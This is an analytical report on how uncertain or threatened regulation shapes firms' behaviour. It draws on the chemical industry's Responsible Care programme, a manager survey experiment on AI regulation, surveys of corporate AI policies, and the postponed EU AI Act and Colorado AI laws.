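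In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule on breach notices so that firms would notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a "high risk", and within 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). The EU's data protection authorities support both changes. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement from their joint board and the EU's own data protection supervisor, says the changes should greatly reduce administrative work without reducing protection. However, *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, by the law firm King & Spalding, warns that regulators could miss breaches where harm is possible but not clearly high, while firms would still have to investigate and document them.

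The proposal would probably reduce unnecessary reports, mainly by making the rule more lenient. The Dublin company could more confidently stop reporting misdirected emails, but in a more serious case it would have to guess what "high" means.

Businesses told the European Commission that they wanted key concepts clarified but opposed a broad reopening of the GDPR, because they had already invested in complying with it. National governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament's talks then stalled over a split in its largest group, as the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in early December in *Digital Omnibus*. A firm revising its breach procedure this winter can't yet tell whether to plan for a 72-hour or a 96-hour deadline.

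## The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. American chemical companies expected stricter laws but didn't know what Congress would pass. They hoped to avoid new laws by improving safety on their own, an option that companies already subject to a law such as the GDPR don't have.

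Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A company with clean plants could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care program. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the association's stated reasons included avoiding government intervention. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

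### What members promised

Responsible Care is a voluntary set of safety commitments for chemical companies. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt them, but no law required companies to join the association. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, handling emergencies, protecting workers and dealing with suppliers and customers.

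The codes listed what companies had to do but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

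### How much effort a threatened law can produce

Economists use the term "background threat" for the prospect that officials will impose binding rules if they judge voluntary effort too weak. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modeled how such a threat affects a bargain between a polluter and a regulator.

Suppose a law would cost a chemical company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. A company that does nothing expects to pay $30 million. It will therefore accept a voluntary agreement that costs up to $30 million, provided the agreement removes the threat, and reject anything more expensive. In symbols, if cutting pollution by *q* costs *C*(*q*), the law would require a cut of *q*\*, and the law's chance of passing is *p*, the company accepts only if

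*C*(*q*) ≤ *pC*(*q*\*).

The amount of pollution this prevents depends on how costs rise as the company cuts more. Suppose cutting *q* tons costs *q*² million dollars and each ton does $20 million of harm. The best cut for society is 10 tons, which the law would also require and which would cost the company $100 million. A 30% chance of that law therefore has an expected cost of $30 million. For that amount the company can cut about 5.5 tons voluntarily, more than half of the full reduction.

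The regulator might have to settle for much less. The law would prevent $200 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. It has a 30% chance of passing, so it is worth $30 million to the regulator. A voluntary cut of only 1.6 tons also has a net benefit of $30 million, and it costs the company $2.7 million.

| Chance of the law | Least the regulator would accept | Most the company would accept |
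|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 tons ($0.3 million) | 3.2 tons ($10 million) |
| 30% | 1.6 tons ($2.7 million) | 5.5 tons ($30 million) |
| 60% | 3.7 tons ($13.5 million) | 7.7 tons ($60 million) |
| 90% | 6.8 tons ($46.8 million) | 9.5 tons ($90 million) |

Bargaining power determines where in this range they end up. They settle on the amount in the last column if the regulator can make a final offer, and on the amount in the middle column if the company can. The regulator would accept even less if getting a law through Congress took a lot of effort.

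Segerson and Miceli find that a company generally agrees to a larger voluntary cut when a law is more likely to pass. If the law is likely enough, the company may even agree to the cut that is best for everyone, partly because a voluntary agreement can let it choose cheaper methods. If it could cut the full 10 tons for $60 million in its own way, it would agree to do so once the law had a 60% chance of passing.

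*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows that a company can also weaken the threat of a law by acting early. Suppose the company cuts 2 tons before any negotiation, at a cost of $4 million. A law would then add $64 million of net benefit instead of $100 million. If the regulator campaigns for it proportionally less, its chance of passing falls from 30% to about 19%. The highest total cost the company would accept in an agreement falls from $30 million to about $22 million, including the $4 million already spent. In the paper's model, early voluntary action makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates an agreement, but better off if the regulator can only propose a law.

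### Free-riding

The $30 million limit applies only if the company's own effort decides whether the law passes. In an industry with many companies, each one can hope that the others will do enough. If one company's effort lowers the chance of a law that would cost it $100 million by 0.3 percentage points, the effort is worth $0.3 million to that company.

A voluntary agreement can succeed even when some companies free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, imagine two identical companies that each emit 10 tons. The regulator will tax them unless they reduce their combined emissions to 16 tons. The tax would leave each company $36 worse off. Cutting 2 tons costs a company $4 and cutting 4 tons costs it $16, so either company would rather make the whole cut alone than pay the tax. The other company then cuts nothing, and they meet the target at a total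 cost of $16, instead of the $8 it would have cost if each had cut 2 tons.

A stricter target puts the agreement at greater risk of collapse. If the regulator wanted combined emissions of 12 tons, a company acting alone would spend $64, the same amount it would lose under the higher tax needed to meet that target, so it would have no reason to prefer acting.

These models assume that companies do what they agree to do. Responsible Care's members had promised no specific reduction and nobody was checking, so they could also free-ride by joining the programme and changing very little.

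### Members' emissions in the first years

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Responsible Care included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the facilities.

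Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual variation in companies' yearly improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared only with itself. That comparison can't detect much because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the program slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

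The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. The codes also called for members to audit and train their suppliers and customers. If non-members improved because of the program, comparing them with members would understate its benefits.

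King and Lenox could do this study only because the chemical industry is one of the most closely measured in the country. The AI developers that have made voluntary commitments are not measured as closely.

### Whether poor performers joined first

King and Lenox themselves found that companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join Responsible Care. These companies had more to learn from other members and more need of a good reputation if something went wrong. This makes a simple comparison of members with non-members unreliable. Companies with old, dirty technology may find it hard to improve under any program, which would make Responsible Care look less effective than it was. Or they may have easy, cheap improvements left to make, which would make it look more effective.

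*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. One is local pressure on the company's other plants. For example, pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Another is whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such companies had probably joined for the lobbying.

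Their early draft covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar non-members' plants. With the correction, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The objection is therefore largely right about the raw gap, most of which came from the kind of company that joined. But the correction did not show that membership reduced emissions. The draft's main estimate is consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

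In 2013, with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the same researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The typical plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would offset about four years of cuts. The change from the draft suggests that the size of the effect depends a lot on the sample and method. The instruments could also be invalid if a company used what it learned at one plant to clean up another, although statistical tests gave no sign that they were. None of these estimates shows that the programme reduced pollution on average.

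A company might pollute more after joining because membership makes regulators and campaigners less suspicious of it. The draft contains some evidence for this kind of token compliance. Plants that had been relatively clean did worst after joining, while the dirtiest plants did somewhat better, perhaps because other members pressured them or shared useful methods.

The program seems to have worked better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found a more favorable result. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may injure its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby.

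### After outside certification

The association responded to criticism by tightening the program. Its spokesman answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its facilities from 2005 onward. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

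*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed once certification became mandatory. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

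These results don't rule out a modest benefit from certification, which could be hard to detect because serious accidents are rare. The likeliest explanation for the lack of a clear effect is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require it to reach any particular level of emissions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the audits were modeled on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which facilities certified under that standard cut pollution more than others did.

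Certification may also have come too late to make much difference. In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required. By 2002 they covered 75%, so non-members had to do most of the same things. The programme didn't prevent new laws, although no one knows how many more Congress would have passed without it.

### Inspections and kept promises

American nuclear power companies had more success with a similar programme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with a large reduction in the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies than the chemical programme did, those companies competed less with one another, and it could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment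 of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

A chemical company that neglected its promises faced only a slightly higher chance of a law covering the whole industry, whereas a nuclear company could lose the use of its own plant. The threat of losing a plant discourages free-riding much more, because other companies' good behavior doesn't protect the one that shirks. King similarly concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

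In 2010 the researchers Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of inspections directly, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to policing themselves. They were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

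The second finding complicates the background-threat model, in which a stronger threat always helps. A reluctant company may sign because of a threat but have little reason to follow through once the pressure eases. The two findings are compatible if regulators keep inspecting after companies join. But regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten, so some of the difference may come from the facilities themselves.

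Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. If the same is true of chemical companies, a program with open membership and no checks would attract many of the companies least likely to keep their promises, because poor performers tend to join first. Outsiders would have trouble telling these companies from the rest.

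## What managers say and do when AI rules are unclear

King and Lenox could compare the chemical companies' promises with the pollution their plants reported to the EPA. Researchers have no comparable record of what companies do to make AI safe, so they mostly ask managers about their plans and staff about how their companies make decisions. The answers suggest that the prospect of a law makes managers more concerned about safety and helps safety teams get money, but they are much weaker evidence of how much companies spend.

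### An experiment with 1,245 managers

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) tests how American managers respond to news of AI regulation. The same four researchers give the detailed results, including those on budgets, in a working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

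The researchers recruited managers through SurveyMonkey in August 2019. They excluded people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees and anyone who was inattentive or answered implausibly fast. That left 1,245 managers in health care, retail and transport, who took about seven minutes on average to respond.

The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups. The control group read that managers need to think about bias, transparency, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. A second group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies disclose how they use AI and how it affects people. A third read about a plan from their own industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration's proposal to approve medical AI before companies sell it. The fourth read that laws on negligence and employment discrimination already apply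 to AI, and the fifth read about California's new privacy law.

All the managers then answered the same questions. On average, they planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes in the following year. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the lenient 10% level.

| What managers read about | Processes using AI | Importance of safety | Importance of privacy and data security | Importance of bias | Share of AI budget for strategy |
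|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | −0.55 | +0.24 | +0.01\* | +0.04\* | +3.0 points |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39\* | +0.30 | +0.09\* | +0.15 | +2.2 points |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.01\* | +2.7 points |
| California's privacy law | −0.44 | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.13\* | +0.4 points\* |

The three columns on importance are in standard deviations of the underlying attitude. An increase of 0.24 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile. The effect is modest, but safety concern rose in all four groups, even though the control group had also just read about safety.

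The result for bias is much weaker. Only the managers who read about their industry's regulator rated bias as more important, and that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that managers respond more to safety because accidents are easier to measure than discrimination.

Planned use of AI fell by 16% among managers who read about the general bill and by 18% among those reminded of existing law. Lee and colleagues conclude that rules from an industry's own regulator discourage AI use less than a general law does, but the gap between those two estimates is smaller than the margin of error, so their conclusion is weak support for industry-specific rules. Companies can also reduce harm by using less AI, without spending anything on controls.

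### What happened to the budgets

The managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six categories: research, hiring, staff training, software from vendors, computing and data, and AI strategy. Those who read about the general bill gave strategy three percentage points more, or $30,000 of a $1 million budget. Most of that increase came from the money for training employees to use AI and buying AI software.

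Lee and colleagues interpret this as regulation making firms "think". A company might well prevent harm by working out which uses of AI are too risky, but it might also hold more meetings without changing anything. The published abstract says the strategy money covers ethical issues, but the questionnaire item was about a strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy.

None of the six categories was safety or security. A manager who wanted to buy monitoring software or hire someone to test for bias would have had to count it under vendors or hiring. The experiment therefore can't show whether managers would spend more on controls.

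The study also leaves unclear whether total AI budgets would change. The estimated effect of the general bill was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a cut of more than half to more than a doubling. Among the 813 managers who gave a budget of at least $10,000, those who had read about their industry's regulator budgeted about 38% more, a borderline result. The researchers dropped smaller answers because some people may have been answering in thousands of dollars. That concern is reasonable, but excluding people based on their answers can distort the comparison between groups.

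### News of a rule is different from ambiguity

Each group read about a different law, so the researchers did not test ambiguity directly. To do that, they would have had to describe the same rule to two groups and make it vaguer or less certain for one of them, as Dolls and colleagues did with carbon prices. Some of the texts also made the law sound more settled than it was. Managers read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act should take effect in 2020, but Brookings describes it as still under debate in 2022. In a November 2019 version, Lee and colleagues reworded their main findings to describe the effects of "information about" regulation instead of regulation itself.

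The reminder of existing law comes closest to testing the effect of ambiguity because it introduced no new rules. The researchers attribute the drop in planned AI use to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI. They may be right, but the managers may simply have remembered that people could sue them, which might have led even a manager who knew exactly what negligence law requires to cut back.

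Misunderstandings about scope may explain part of the response to the general bill. The bill would have covered companies with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million people, but the text did not mention these thresholds. Managers at firms with revenue below $10 million cut their planned AI use by about a fifth and raised strategy's share of the budget by 5.8 percentage points. Most were probably reacting to a law that would not have covered their firms. At larger firms, the strategy share did not change.

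Transport managers in the regulator group read that the road safety agency wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars and preferred voluntary guidance. They still rated safety as much more important than the control group did, and gave strategy 6.8 points more. Only about 50 managers read this text, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that mentioning a safety regulator can draw attention to safety even when the regulator promises to be lenient.

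All of this took place three years before ChatGPT was released. Managers now know far more about AI, and many employees use it without waiting for management to decide, so companies may find it harder to respond to a law by using less AI.

### How a law that may never come can raise spending

More recent evidence comes from people who work on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on safety, fairness, privacy and similar problems. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave this work lower priority than building and launching products. Staff who want money for it often cite the law, telling executives that the work is a condition of operating in a regulated market. This argument doesn't depend on executives caring about ethics, and it works especially well in companies that already have a strong legal or compliance department. Staff have used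 Europe's data protection law this way, as well as the EU's AI Act before it applied.

Suppose the Denver staffing company recruits in a state that is considering a law requiring companies to test their hiring tools. Building a testing team now would cost $300,000 and save the company $120,000 in lawsuits and lost clients, whether or not the law passes. If no law were being considered, the company wouldn't build the team, because it would lose $180,000. If the law passes and the company has no team, it will have to hire consultants quickly and temporarily switch off its ranking tool, at a net cost of $600,000.

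The company should build the team now if the law has more than a 30% chance of passing, because 30% of the $600,000 cost of waiting is $180,000, the cost of building now. At 40%, waiting has an expected cost of $240,000, so the company should build the team even though the law probably won't pass. The threshold for the coal plant in the earlier example was 75% because waiting made its scrubber only slightly more expensive.

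Doubt about what the law will require has the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the law, if it passes, will demand a different kind of test, so that the company has to pay the $600,000 even if it has already built the team. At a 40% chance of passage, the expected cost is $300,000 for building the team now and still $240,000 for waiting. The company would wait unless the chance of passage exceeded 60%.

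Companies that face both kinds of doubt have good reason to start with work that would be useful under any version of the law, such as listing all their AI systems or putting someone in charge of them. The managers' preference for strategy in the 2019 experiment is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

A company's safety team competes with other teams for money and may exaggerate the legal threat, as Dobbin says personnel specialists did after the Civil Rights Act. The example leaves this out because it treats the company as a single decision-maker. Exaggeration could lead the company to overinvest as a defense against legal risk, or to adopt a formal requirement that it does little to carry out. In studies of finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, Deng and colleagues found that companies often formally required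 fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

The review cites only about a dozen studies for the claim that the law helps staff get funding, and the staff studied may overestimate their own persuasiveness. Some also said that customers' demands had helped them gain support, so some of the spending attributed to the law might have happened anyway. Most of the studies predate the wide use of generative AI in business or don't focus on it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has to comply with many of these laws.

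### How many companies have an AI policy

Surveys of companies mostly cover whether they have an AI policy, which is easier for them to answer than how much they spend. The largest recent one comes from ISACA, a professional body for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 30% had a limited policy and 25% had no active policy. ISACA sells training and certificates, so it has some interest in reporting a gap.

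Businesses that sell AI services or events have a stronger interest in the survey results. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey by a business conference organizer, in which 27% of organizations had neither an AI policy nor plans for one. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI controls, surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with the AI systems their companies were deploying.

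Public filings avoid some of these problems. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examined the forms that 100 of the largest American money managers file with regulators. Of those managers, 75 disclosed that they used AI, and 24 of the 75 also disclosed a formal governance policy.

| Source | Who answered | Who ran it | What counted | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
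| ISACA, 2025 | 3,029 audit, security and related professionals | Professional body | A comprehensive AI policy | 28% |
| ISACA, 2026 | More than 3,400 of the same kinds of professionals | Professional body | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Bacudo, 2026 | 185 "transformation leaders" | Conference organizer (interested) | An AI governance policy | 46% |
| *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, 2026 | 75 large money managers that disclosed AI use | Researchers, using public filings | A formal governance policy disclosed in the filing | 32% |

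Most of the disagreement could come from the definitions. If ISACA had counted limited policies, its 2026 figure would be 68% instead of 38%. The conference organizer surveyed only 185 people, which alone gives its 46% a margin of error of about seven points, and the people on its list may not be typical. The filings probably understate the true share because a money manager can have a policy without mentioning it.

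The finance paper also cites an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The paper argues that the real share is probably higher, since people who follow AI closely are more likely to vote. But people worried about the gap may also be more likely to vote, so the poll could be off in either direction.

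ISACA's comparison between years is more useful because ISACA asked similar people a similar question each time. The share of organizations with a comprehensive policy rose by ten percentage points while Europe and Colorado were moving to postpone their AI laws. Legal uncertainty evidently didn't stop companies from writing policies, although a written policy is about the cheapest control a company can adopt.

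These surveys are even less informative about budgets for AI security. Bacudo contrasts a 46% rise in the share of organizations increasing investment in AI projects with a 7% rise in adoption of governance policies. But a company can raise its AI spending every year and needs to adopt a policy only once, so the two rates would differ even if companies were being careful. Neither figure measures spending on security. It would be more useful for researchers to ask companies how many dollars they spent last year on particular controls, such as testing, access limits and monitoring. Insurers' questionnaires are closer to this, since insurers ask about particular controls and a company can lose its cover if it answers falsely.

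### Why companies say they hold back

The best evidence on why companies hold back from using AI comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which surveys businesses for reports such as *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026). Eurostat asks enterprises that have considered AI but don't use it to choose one or more reasons from a list.

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports that 70.3% of such companies cited a lack of expertise in 2025. Unclear legal consequences came second at 53.6%, barely changed from 52.5% in 2024, followed by worries about data protection at 52.7%. Only 17.8% said AI wouldn't be useful to them.

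The 53.6% who cited legal uncertainty are a share of the 11.1% of enterprises that had considered AI without using it, or about 6% of all the enterprises Eurostat covers. Euronews (2026) gives 7.5% of European businesses, from an analysis that seems to have combined the national figures differently. An accurate summary of the survey can therefore report that more than half of companies cite legal uncertainty or that fewer than one in ten do, depending on which companies are counted. The survey leaves out finance and businesses with fewer than ten people.

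Sponsors with a stake in the answer often word the question differently. White & Case (2026), a law firm, asked life sciences companies whether they agreed that "lack of legal certainty is a barrier to the use of AI" in their company. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and this statement included no other barrier. Eurostat let respondents choose legal doubt alongside lack of skills or usefulness, so its ranking is more informative. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, North American finance chiefs' main concerns about AI governance were uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks (*North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management*, 2026).

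Eurostat and White & Case ask about using AI, not about making it safe, so the answers aren't evidence that companies underinvest in controls. Eurostat also doesn't put its question to the 20% of European enterprises that already use AI, which are the companies that need controls.

### From stated plans to actual spending

Random assignment makes the 2019 experiment good evidence that reading about a law changed what managers said, but the experiment can't show that their companies would have spent differently. The managers risked nothing by giving a careful-sounding answer, and some of them may have had no say over their company's AI budget. Their concern could also have faded long before their companies set the next budget.

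Companies' reports about themselves can also mislead when money is at stake. For example, Responsible Care's yearly self-assessments were not associated with faster cuts in pollution. An AI policy is easier to confirm than a manager's intentions, but someone would still have to check whether anyone follows it.

Surveys are more reliable on which problems worry managers than on how much money companies spend. To measure the effect of unclear rules on spending, researchers would need to track the same companies' purchases, hiring and testing before and after a law became more or less certain. They could use a postponed deadline as a test if it applied to some companies' systems but not to similar systems.

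## Postponed AI laws in Europe and Colorado

In 2026 the European Union and Colorado both postponed their main AI rules. The EU's new dates became law six days before the old deadline, and Colorado replaced its law about seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Companies that had prepared on time gained no legal advantage over companies that had done nothing. The delays may have kept some companies from buying the wrong controls, but other companies may have learned from them not to prepare.

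### What Europe asks of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has its most detailed rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Those that stand alone and serve sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, were due to comply from August 2, 2026. Those built into products that already have to meet European safety rules, like medical devices and lifts, had until August 2, 2027.

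The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) summarizes the duties of a company that develops a high-risk AI system. The company must manage the quality of its data, document the system, keep records, inform users and make sure people can oversee the system. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Before selling it, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against all these requirements.

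Suppose a company in Lyon sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the tool to be accurate but sets no maximum error rate, so the company has to guess how many mistakes are too many and how to count them. Technical standards were supposed to settle these questions. Following them is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows them meets the requirements. In some cases it can then assess its own system instead of paying an outside assessor.

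### Standards that came too late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. They missed the deadline of August 31, 2025. *What happened*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Existing standards work also didn't cover everything in the Act.

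The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists a dozen sets of guidelines that officials were still preparing that November, including one on which systems count as high-risk. Many national governments had also missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. A company could therefore be unsure whether the Act covered its system, what it required and who would enforce it.

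In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had joined the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. The most common complaints were ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance (75%), followed by late standards (52.5%). In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, more firms cited doubts about the law's scope (30%) than trouble getting standards and guidance (18%), and a small firm has little use for a standard until it knows whether the Act applies to it.

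The standards bodies then tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The committee will deal with any remaining comments in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published. A company that follows the first version may soon have to adapt to a second.

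The quality management standard took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management standard as still in development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says officials must still review each published standard before companies that follow it get the legal presumption.

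### A fixed date instead of a floating one

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it confirmed that standards, guidelines or similar tools were available to help companies comply. The rules would then apply to stand-alone systems after six months and to AI in products after 12 months. Without that confirmation, they would still apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products from August 2, 2028.

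This would have spared companies from complying before help was available, unless the final dates arrived first. But they wouldn't have known when the rules would start. Suppose the Lyon company needs a year to test its tool and prepare the documents. With only six months' notice, it would have to start before the Commission's decision or finish late. If the date is fixed at December 2, 2027, it can start in December 2026 and finish on time.

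The European Parliament rejected the floating date for roughly this reason. Its committees accepted that the standards, guidelines and assessment system were late enough to justify a delay. But they argued that companies needed "legal certainty and predictability" to plan their investments (PPC Land, *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, 2026). The full Parliament voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates on March 26, 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, had already chosen the same dates on March 13 (Niestadt, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

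Businesses disagreed about the floating date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance, while CCIA Europe, a technology association, wanted fixed dates. Smaller firms may have cared more about standards because they have fewer lawyers to interpret the Act without them. Two telecoms associations wanted the start date to be a full year after the standards were in place.

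The Council gave the amendment final approval on June 29, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms.

Fixed dates also have a drawback. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the rules will now start whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to make companies comply without them or postpone the rules a second time.

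The Commission also wanted to drop a registration requirement for companies that decide their system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Council and Parliament's committees wanted to keep a simplified version. Registration would let outsiders see which companies had made that decision, which they couldn't see under New York's hiring law.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

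Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI Act in 2024 but asked lawmakers to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes in 2025, and a special session that year only postponed the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. A judge then granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, as HR Dive (2026) reported. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement.

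Law firms couldn't predict the repeal of Colorado's AI law. Shortly before it, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) still advised employers to prepare as though the law would start on June 30, which was reasonable at the time. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the main changes in the replacement law.

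| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management program | Yes | No |
| Carry out impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Tell people about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Let people correct their data and challenge a decision | Yes | Yes, with some limits |

Suppose the Denver staffing company had spent $100,000 on a risk program and an impact assessment, and $50,000 on notices and appeals. The new law requires only the notices and appeals, but other laws still ban discrimination, and complying with the new law is no defense under them. The assessment was therefore worth the money if it led the company to fix a biased ranking, though the repeal made it worthless if the company bought it only to have a document on file.

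As of late November, the new law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended because of xAI's case, but the April order concerned the law that Colorado has since repealed, so it would be risky for a company to rely on that suspension. The order also allowed xAI to bring a new challenge after lawmakers replaced the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), so the replacement could end up in court as well.

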